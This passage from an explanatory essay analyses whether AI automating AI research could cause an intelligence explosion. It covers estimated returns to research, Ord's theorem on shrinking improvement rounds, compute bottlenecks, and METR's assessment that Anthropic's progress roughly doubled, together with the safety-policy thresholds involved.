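| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 16 | 32 | 183 |
| 7 | 35 | 128 | 137,000 |
| 10 | 95 | 1,024 | beyond the infinite point |

In the last column, efficiency becomes infinite after about 7.7 years. (With β at 1, an r of 1.2 needs a λ of 1.2, which is above the usual limit. If λ is 1 instead, each doubling takes 11% less time when r is 1.2 and 19% more when r is 0.8.)

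Even the slowing case brings a 95-fold improvement in a decade, which people living through it might still find overwhelming.

In this model, as in Solomonoff's equations, which in effect set β to 0, the researchers don't get smarter. Their number grows because the software needs less computing power to run. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion", and suggests it is a lower limit on what could happen, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

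### Estimates of r for software

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. Nobody can observe r in that situation yet, so they looked at how much software had improved as the number of human researchers grew. Most of their figures come from the research group Epoch AI.

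| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within given limits) | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

The estimate of r for algorithms in general is crude. It comes from dividing the typical algorithm's improvement of 28% a year by the growth in the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States, about 7% a year, which gives 4. The image recognition estimate is better and more relevant, but it ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so r could be above or below 1.

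Eth and Davidson then adjusted for what the figures leave out. Companies improve AI after its main training, for example by fine-tuning it, and these gains multiply the gains from better training. Including them could as much as double r. Software also gains new abilities, which efficiency figures don't measure, and counting these might double r again. Their best guess for the current value of r was therefore about 1 to 4.

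They cut this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed supply of chips, because past researchers had more computing power every year, which let them run more experiments and find algorithms that work only at a larger scale. After these adjustments, the result depends at least as much on judgement as on measurement. A later, more direct estimate by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which Tadepalli reports, puts r for language models at 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, but it too comes from years when computing power was growing.

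Progress could also jump when AI takes over the research, whatever the value of r. Forethought estimates that the chips used to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Software efficiency was doubling about every six months in 2025, and Eth and Davidson guessed that having so many copies do research might shorten this to a month or two. If it fell to one month and r were 0.7, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software efficiency would then improve about 30-fold in a little under a year, even though each doubling took longer than the last.

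If r were 3, the doublings after the first would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. But a fixed set of chips can do only so much, so r must fall to zero as software approaches that limit. Eth and Davidson, like Yudkowsky, doubt that the limit lies just above human ability.

### Does the loop pay for itself today?

These estimates describe a future in which AI does all AI research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the present loop is strong enough for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI capabilities would keep improving at a rising rate without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time.

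They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. The calculation has three steps:

1. Raising the score by one point takes algorithms that are roughly 15% more efficient.
2. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so r is about 1, and 15% more efficiency takes about 15% more research.
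3. One extra point therefore has to make research at least 15% more productive to pay for the next point.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much each point has raised engineers' productivity. In February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding tool Claude Code, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that it made them about four times as productive. Over roughly the same period, the score of Anthropic's models rose 16 points. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the 15% needed.

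If each point had raised research productivity by a compounding 15%, those 16 points would have made research more than nine times as productive. A single doubling of algorithmic efficiency also falls short. It adds about 4.5 points, which at 9% a point makes research just under 50% more productive, but research would have to become about twice as productive to keep up.

The true gain may be lower than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, since staff were judging their own work. AI may also speed up an engineer's tasks more than it speeds up the whole project, because research needs computing power as well as labour.

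However, 9% is an average, and the gain per point has probably been rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of those eight would have been worth 19%, well above the threshold.

The 15% threshold is uncertain too. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but published estimates differ widely. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as one estimate suggests, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, which the loop meets. If efficiency grows only 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to about 18%. The calculation suggests that a self-sustaining acceleration was unlikely in 2025 and early 2026, but the result is too close to the threshold to rule out one in the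 near future.

### Spurts and extra loops

Passing the test once would not guarantee lasting acceleration. If AI can improve only one of two necessary parts of a system, the other becomes a weak link and progress stalls. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

Other loops could add to the software loop. Better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more chips and data, which make AI better still. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek developed a general theory of such connected loops in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues apply a version of it to AI in which the strengths of the loops add together, and acceleration sustains itself if their total is above 1.

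At 9% a point, the software loop has a strength of about 0.6, so the loops through chips and data would have to supply the other 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated those loops. The theory shows that several loops can together produce acceleration even when none could alone, and that a test that holds chips fixed can miss acceleration in AI progress as a whole.

### Why capability and efficiency must both improve

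An AI company could have plenty of AI labour that cannot do the remaining work, or very able AI that it can run in only a few copies. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with one number, which does not separate these problems. Tadepalli's model separates them by defining capability as the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing power.

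Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run AI that does as much work as another 1,000. If the AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, it can do more kinds of tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them. So research output can never be more than double what the humans could do alone.

Now suppose that efficiency improves without limit, but AI can do only half the tasks. The company has unlimited AI labour for those tasks, and its 1,000 people do the rest. Under Tadepalli's main assumption about how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another, research output can never exceed about six times what the people could produce alone.

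Each half of the model has its own returns to research, and both must be above 1 for an explosion. The cost of running AI at a given level of performance has been falling about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies has been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Comparing these rates gives returns of 1.07 for efficiency, so each doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient.

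For capability, Tadepalli uses the evaluation group METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete to estimate how fast the share of tasks that only humans can do is shrinking. Each doubling of research cuts that share to about 40% of what it was. This raises the limit that human work places on research by a factor of about 11, which corresponds to returns of 3.45.

To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence.

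| Returns to research | Main estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

An explosion therefore occurs in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak and the input ranges are partly a matter of choice. The main estimate for capability is also higher than the median across the simulations, which is only 2.01.

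The more reliable result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle. It has the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. When the simulations are ranked by the speed of efficiency progress, 85% of the fastest fifth produce an explosion and none of the slowest fifth do.

Efficiency is also where the estimates vary most. Tadepalli averages four estimates, giving half the weight to one based on the prices of AI models that anyone can download. Returns would be about 1.4 using that estimate alone and about 0.1 using only the lowest.

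The low estimate bears directly on what happens when the supply of chips is fixed. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for an efficiency gain of nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but almost all of it came from changes that help more as systems get larger. Only a gain of about 2.6-fold did not depend on size. If future improvements are similar, better algorithms may bring little benefit until someone builds more chips.

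The result also depends on what counts as a research input. Counting the computing power used for experiments, alongside staff, lowers the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.8, which changes the result from acceleration to a slowdown.

### Why the two papers differ

Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1 for returns to research, and Tadepalli uses nearly the same value, 1.07, for efficiency. Yet Cunningham and colleagues find that the loop is currently too weak, while Tadepalli finds an explosion in about half of the simulations.

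The main reason is that they ask about different times. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether better AI is helping research enough now, while people still do much of the work. Tadepalli asks where the process would eventually lead if AI's share of the work kept growing as it has. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency currently makes research just under 50% more productive. In Tadepalli's model, once AI does nearly all the tasks, doubling efficiency nearly doubles research output. With returns of 1.07, that would be barely enough for progress to accelerate.

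Both results could therefore be right, because AI progress might be unable to sustain its own acceleration in 2026 and still be on course to do so later. But Tadepalli's conclusion depends on past trends continuing until then, a much stronger assumption than any in the calculation about the present.

They also measure different kinds of efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues consider reductions in the computing power needed to train a model, and they judge the benefit from what engineers report. Tadepalli considers reductions in the computing power needed to run a model and doesn't use engineers' reports. A company could make progress on one kind of efficiency faster than on the other.

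### What neither paper measures

Neither paper directly measures how much more research a company gets done when it adopts a better model. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial. A company could, for instance, give some teams the new model and others the old one, then compare their results. Cunningham and colleagues also found no data on what share of their research budgets AI companies spend on running AI researchers. The companies could publish that figure, along with the computing power they use to train each new model.

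Limited computing power for experiments could hold everything back, but Tadepalli's model leaves this limit out, and Cunningham and colleagues have too little data to say how much it matters. Their index also cannot show whether AI is improving broadly or mainly at the narrow skills that help AI research.

For the dispute about superhuman minds, the most important gap in Tadepalli's model is its treatment of research judgement. If an AI became better than any person at choosing which experiments to run, the model would count this only as doing an existing task more efficiently. If that judgement led to discoveries that no number of ordinary researchers would make, the model would leave out the effect that Good and Yudkowsky expected to matter most. The model also always leaves some tasks to humans, so it cannot describe what happens once AI does them all.

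### The same test for people

Research is much harder to accelerate if only people do it. More efficient software can run more AI researchers on the same chips, but better technology no longer produces more human scientists, because richer people now have fewer children. If L is fixed, growth accelerates in Jones's equation only if β is below 0, which means that each discovery makes the next percentage gain easier. Bloom and colleagues found that these gains became harder in every area they studied.

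The historical data on research productivity already include the effect of better tools, so those tools are not a separate reason to expect human-driven progress to accelerate. Chip engineers got faster computers and better design software every few years, yet keeping chip density doubling at the same pace still took 18 times as many engineers.

Expanding the research workforce by a steady percentage each year doesn't accelerate progress either. In chips, where r was about 5, research effort grew by about 7% a year and progress continued at a steady exponential rate. To speed progress up, the workforce would have had to grow by a larger percentage each year. Countries could employ more of their people as researchers, but if r is 0.32, having ten times as many would eventually make the economy only about twice as productive as it would otherwise be.

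So human-driven research may not accelerate even if r is high. If AI does its own research, r only has to be slightly above 1 for progress to accelerate, or even lower if money buys machine workers, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's model.

Enhanced humans could in principle create a self-sustaining feedback loop too, if better technology made each person a more capable researcher. With r at 0.32, the loop would sustain itself only if each doubling of technology made existing researchers almost nine times as productive, beyond the help that new tools have always given.

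## How short each round of improvement can become

In Jones's equation, efficiency becomes infinite at a finite date if AI does all the research and r is even slightly above 1. This is possible because each improvement in the equation speeds up research as soon as it appears. In practice, improvements come in rounds, because a company has to design and train a better model before that model can work on the next one.

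Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and argues that it largely determines whether growth can become vertical. He compares the process to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the howl gets louder in steps of that length. A smooth equation describes such short steps well, but a round of AI research can last months or years.

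### Infinitely many rounds

Suppose a system starts with a capability of 10 and squares it once a year, which is the doubly exponential growth that Kurzweil expects. After ten years, its capability has 1,025 digits. It still never becomes infinite, because only finitely many rounds happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

On a graph of progress, the slope is the improvement in each round divided by the length of the round. Bigger improvements make the graph steeper, but the improvement in any one round is finite, so the graph can become vertical, with an infinite slope, by a fixed date only if the length of a round shrinks towards zero.

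Ord turns this into a theorem. When progress comes in rounds, capability becomes infinite at a finite date if both of these conditions hold, and not otherwise:

1. The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who wrote puzzles about infinitely many steps.
2. The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

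Rounds can shrink towards zero and still fail the first condition. If they last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit. About 12,000 of them fit into the first ten years, but no finite period can hold infinitely many. Rounds that halve in length each time do meet the condition.

The second condition is much easier to meet, because gains can shrink and still add up to infinity, as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on do. So a system that makes these gains in rounds that each take half as long as the last would reach infinite capability in a finite time, while the system that squares its capability every year would not.

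Forecasters usually track doubling time, which can hide the difference between shorter rounds and larger gains per round. If a three-month round makes a system a thousand times as capable, its capability has doubled about every nine days on average, but the company still has to wait three months for the next model. If the gains kept getting larger, the doubling time could fall towards zero, but growth would never become vertical while each round still took three months.

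Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in the first year and about 260,000-fold in the second. It would still be finite at every date, although in many models a growth rate that keeps rising counts as growth towards infinity.

He concludes that nobody can confirm or rule out vertical growth from a few months or years of measurements without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Knowing how short the rounds can become helps, so he suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

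Some measures can become infinite after only a small improvement. If engineers rate a program by its average time between mistakes, its score becomes infinite when it stops making mistakes, even though its accuracy may have risen only from 99.9% to 100%.

### A shortest possible round

In the simplest speed explosion, computing speed doubles in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on, and becomes infinite after four years. If no round could take less than three months, speed would keep growing but never become infinite.

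| Years from start | Speed with no shortest round | Speed if rounds take at least 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 |

The two columns are identical for nearly four years. After that, speed in the second column no longer climbs toward a vertical line and settles into doubling every three months, or growing sixteenfold a year. The minimum length of a round also determines the eventual growth rate. If the minimum were six months, speed would eventually grow fourfold a year, and if it were one month, about 4,000-fold.

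Ord thinks some limit of this kind is very likely. The loops that could improve AI take anywhere from seconds to decades. An AI can rewrite the software that organises its own work in seconds, but designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades. The quickest loops improve only a small part of the system, so he expects their gains to run out unless the slower parts improve too.

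He describes four phases that an explosion might go through:

1. Humans do the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth accelerates.
3. The rounds reach their shortest possible length, and capability grows exponentially at machine speed.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The third phase is exponential only if every round multiplies capability by the same factor. If each round added a fixed amount, growth would become linear. The limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data could set the ceiling in the fourth phase, and Ord points out that any of these might stop progress far short of a perfect reasoner.

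### Software, chip designs and chip factories

How short the rounds can get depends on what the AI is improving. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson and colleagues compare three feedback loops and expect AI to take them over in the order shown.

| What AI improves | Main delay in each round | Chance that the loop could accelerate by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
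| Software | About 3 months to train a leading model | about 50% | about a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Months to fit new technology into factories, then many months to print the chips | about 65% | about a millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | about 80% | about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth |

Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough, and the chances don't account for human obstacles such as regulation. The estimates still give some reason to doubt a sudden spike, because the loop with the shortest rounds is the least likely to keep accelerating without help from the others.

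A factory can begin printing a new chip design within weeks, but printing it in large numbers takes much longer. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months, so Davidson and colleagues estimate that printing as many chips as already existed would take about a year. A company could get enough chips for one large training run sooner by giving that run a bigger share of them.

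The delays could also shrink. If AI first improves software, it might then find quicker ways to fit out a chip factory. Davidson and colleagues think it conceivable that the effective computing power for training, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, could eventually double every day or so, compared with about every three months recently. They offer daily doubling as a possible upper limit, not a forecast, and base it partly on improvements that a company could make to finished models and test within a day.

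They think AI is very unlikely to go from human level to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days, the fastest scenario in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, because chips are scarce and training a new model takes months.

### Training the next model

A software loop could in principle get around the training delay by making training more efficient. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the trade-off. Suppose software efficiency must double five times to double the speed of research. To halve the length of the whole round, developers must also halve training time. They can use a sixth doubling to train an equally good model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. Acceleration then needs six doublings instead of five, so it takes about 20% longer.

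The delay is much larger if AI takes over the research suddenly, before training runs have had time to shorten. In one of Forethought's simulations, software becomes infinitely efficient after five months if every improvement takes effect immediately. If the company has to retrain its AI, this takes 16 months when a training run initially lasts 100 days, and ten months when it initially lasts 30 days. These simulations reach infinity because they set no minimum length for a training run. Under Ord's theorem, a minimum would remove the infinity.

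The same problem affects a calculation in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The calculation assumes that AI does all AI research. The first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

By then, a doubling takes about two weeks. If a training run still took three months, software would double about six times before the run finished. The company could use those gains only if it could add them to existing models or make its runs much shorter. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities but say nobody has direct evidence of how far either can go.

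### Can thinking replace experiments?

Before a company spends months training a large model, its researchers test their ideas on smaller ones. A million AI researchers could suggest improvements very quickly, but if the company had no more chips than before, most of their experiments would have to wait. Rounds of improvement could still get much shorter if better thinking reduced the number of experiments needed.

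Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between computing power and researchers from 2014 to 2024, as computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The companies should have shifted heavily towards computing power if it can easily replace researchers, but hardly changed the mixture if research needs both in fixed proportions.

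Whitfill and Wu measured σ, which shows how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for a fixed supply of computing power. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply eventually holds research back, however many AI researchers there are. A software intelligence explosion would then be possible only if discoveries made further progress so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could start one too. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

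Their first estimate of σ was 2.58, so thinking could replace computing power very well. For the second, they counted experiments instead of raw computing power, assuming that useful experiments must get bigger as the leading models do. That estimate was −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that thinking cannot replace experiments at all.

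The estimates conflict because a unit of computing power got cheaper while an experiment close to the size of a leading model got more expensive. The companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power. The first model uses the price per unit, so they appear to have switched to computing power because it got cheaper. Under the second model, which uses the price per experiment, they appear to have paid more because they could not do without it.

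Better software does not help in the second model, because it makes the leading AI models more powerful in the same proportion as it reduces the computing power that experiments need. Learning from smaller experiments could help. If tests at a thousandth of full size gave reliable results, the computing power for one full-size run would be enough for a thousand tests. But that would be a one-time gain, and AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests to remove the limit.

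The data consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI in that year, in which experiments used about nine times as much computing power as the final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but a changing one could badly distort the second estimate. The first estimate is also uncertain, because it fell to 0.89, slightly below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently.

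Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies randomly assign teams different numbers of researchers and amounts of computing power. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides later and more direct evidence. Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models and human experts eight AI research problems, each with up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip. The models and experts only chose the experiments and interpreted the results. The same AI coder ran all the experiments, so that coding skill would not affect the comparison.

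The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempts, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, leading models' efficiency by this measure had doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the models' final results within the 40-hour limit showed no such acceleration.

Longer thinking also seemed to help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments, it became 38% more efficient and the total cost rose by 53%, though the margin of error for the efficiency gain includes zero.

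So good judgement can replace some computing time, at least in small experiments. This result supports Whitfill and Wu's first estimate more than their second, but it does not test the assumption behind the second, because every experiment ran on a single chip. The problems also had unusually clear scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the problems, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient.

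A company can't always save time by using more chips. With a hundred chips, it can run a hundred experiments at once, but it can't use the result of one to design the others. If a project needs ten one-week experiments and each depends on the last, it takes ten weeks however many chips and researchers are available. Epoch AI notes that limits on parallel work add a parameter to models of self-improvement, alongside how quickly ideas get harder to find. An explosion predicted by a model in which all the research can be done at once may therefore come later, or not at all.

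### Experiments that nature times

Faster chips shorten experiments on software, but they don't shorten a pregnancy. A mouse carries its young for about three weeks, and the young need about six more weeks to mature, so a study of ten generations takes nearly two years. Doctors have to wait five years to find out whether a treatment keeps cancer patients alive that long.

Suppose a drug company needs three such trials, each building on the one before, and spends two years preparing for each. The programme takes 21 years. If AI eliminated the preparation time, the programme would still take 15 years.

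The company could instead test a hundred drugs at once and choose the best after five years. It would probably find a better drug, but it would still have to wait five years before using the results to design another. The extra trials make each round more productive (Ord's "rise") without making it shorter (his "run").

Researchers can sometimes measure an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, instead of waiting to see how long patients survive. They first need evidence from long trials that the sign predicts survival. AI could search old trials for such signs, but a sign that predicts survival with one type of drug may not do so with a new type. Accurate simulations of the body would save more time, though scientists would also have to check those against real patients.

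Chan and colleagues expect progress in fields such as biology to depend on slower and more expensive real-world feedback. They accept that even superhuman AI might not greatly speed up technological progress, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

The delays will differ greatly between fields. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on a field depends on how many of its research tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how strong the remaining bottlenecks are. An AI equally good at designing software and cancer drugs could still transform software much sooner, because a programmer can test a new version the same afternoon.

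### Human rounds and machine rounds

Ord's theorem also applies to progress without AI. In von Foerster's formula, the population doubles in about half the time left before it becomes infinite. Eighteen months before that date, it would have to double in nine months, the length of a pregnancy. Each round of genetic enhancement takes about 25 years. Better tools can spread much faster, but people still have to learn to use them and then think about the results at human speed.

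None of these human-driven rounds of improvement can shrink towards zero time. As far as anyone knows, neither can rounds that depend on AI training, experiments or chip factories. Infinitely fast progress is therefore unlikely by any route.

The shortest possible rounds still differ greatly between humans and machines. If every round doubled capability, 25-year rounds would make it grow 2.8% a year, about as fast as an ordinary economy, while three-month rounds would make it grow sixteenfold a year. Machines could keep a large advantage without doubling their capability every round, and some improvements to existing models take only days.

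AI could also cause a spike without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Ord considers a world in which AI simply makes AI research ten times as fast, so companies make a decade's progress every year. The shape of the curve would not change, but people might find it just as hard to keep up with as accelerating growth. Progress would also be very uneven. After two and a half years, AI research would have made 25 years' worth of progress at the old rate, while a five-year drug trial begun on the first day would be only half finished.

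## What has sped up so far

Ord's tenfold speed-up was hypothetical. The closest measurement covers only one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its Claude models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR thought AI was probably the main cause.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

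The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

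Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR wrote that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", with the stated aim of not helping other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of how fast algorithms were improving and details of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check METR's reasoning and have to rely on its judgement. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing all of it would not have settled the matter.

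Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors might pay more for a company whose product helps to improve itself, which gave Anthropic a reason to welcome the result. But the result also suggested that the company had reached one of its own safety thresholds, which was a reason not to welcome it. METR itself disclosed that a member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

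### Two speeds

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the score rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast it has risen since.

| Analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
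| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The second row matters more than the interval in the first. A value of 1.1 means hardly anything has changed, so the result depends a good deal on choices that reasonable analysts could make differently.

METR says the figure across all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, and otherwise no change of pace.

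A steady rise in the score is already exponential progress, because each additional point on Epoch's index requires algorithms that are a fixed percentage more efficient. If Anthropic's index works the same way, a quantity that used to triple every year would now grow about eightfold every year. That is faster exponential growth, but comparing only two periods can't show whether the growth rate is still rising.

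A doubling of speed is also too small to count as a spike. In Hanson's account of economic history, farming made the economy grow about 250 times as fast as it had under hunting, and industry made it grow about 140 times as fast again. A twofold speed-up gives Anthropic two years of its old progress in one year. The pace would have to double several more times to come close to those jumps, and the speed-up would have to extend well beyond benchmark scores.

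### What caused the speed-up

Companies usually train each generation of models with more computing power than the last, which makes the models better. Anthropic was already adding computing power in the earlier period, so added computing power could explain the faster progress only if its growth had also sped up. METR examined Anthropic's internal figures and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

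That excludes only one rival explanation. Anthropic's researchers may still have had a run of good ideas, or the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR tentatively guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but its reasons are redacted. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI accounts for a speed-up of roughly 1.7 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reach the same number in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

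People seem to have done more to start the acceleration than to sustain it. METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the faster progress of late 2025. When Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it attributed the gains it could identify to research its staff had done without significant help from AI. If both accounts are right, human discoveries produced better models, which then took over more of the research.

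The size of the effect surprised many people who study it. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), AI experts gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would be three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have records of unusually accurate predictions, gave it 8%. Less than three months before METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues' model put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times by November 2026 at under 4%, even on its most aggressive settings.

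Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. Several different extrapolations support the date, but METR's assessment influenced their forecast most, so a mistake in it would affect much of their case. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This makes continued acceleration more plausible, but outsiders cannot confirm it from the public evidence.

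### A threshold of two

Anthropic has to decide whether its speed-up is above or below two because of a rule in its safety policy. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the rule, the company reaches a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" when both of these are true:

1. It observes or expects progress twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
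2. The cause is plausibly AI automating the research, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that the speed-up from AI was large but less than twofold. A private version of the report was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called a figure above two plausible. METR read the private version and used one of Anthropic's leading indicators to calculate that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

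In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra argued that it already had.

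On November 10, Anthropic stated in its amended S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares in the United States, that it had met the threshold. It said it had reached this conclusion "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy counts an expected doubling, so the announcement is weak evidence that AI had already doubled the pace.

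METR's assessment covers OpenAI only indirectly, through the figure of 1.4 for all developers. OpenAI also uses a different standard. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety thresholds, puts AI self-improvement at the highest level if an AI outperforms human research scientists, or if OpenAI produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. Anthropic's twofold speed-up would fall well short of that pace. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, so OpenAI too regarded full automation as some way off.

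### Eight times the code

Anthropic published its own evidence of acceleration five months before METR did. *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) reports that the company's engineers were each shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in February 2025, according to *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026).

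Eight times the code need not mean eight times the research, because researchers also read, think, plan experiments and interpret results. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used a standard economic model to estimate the difference. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI arrived, the model is:

research output = (amount of code)^½ × (amount of other work)^½

With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by √8, or about 2.8 times.

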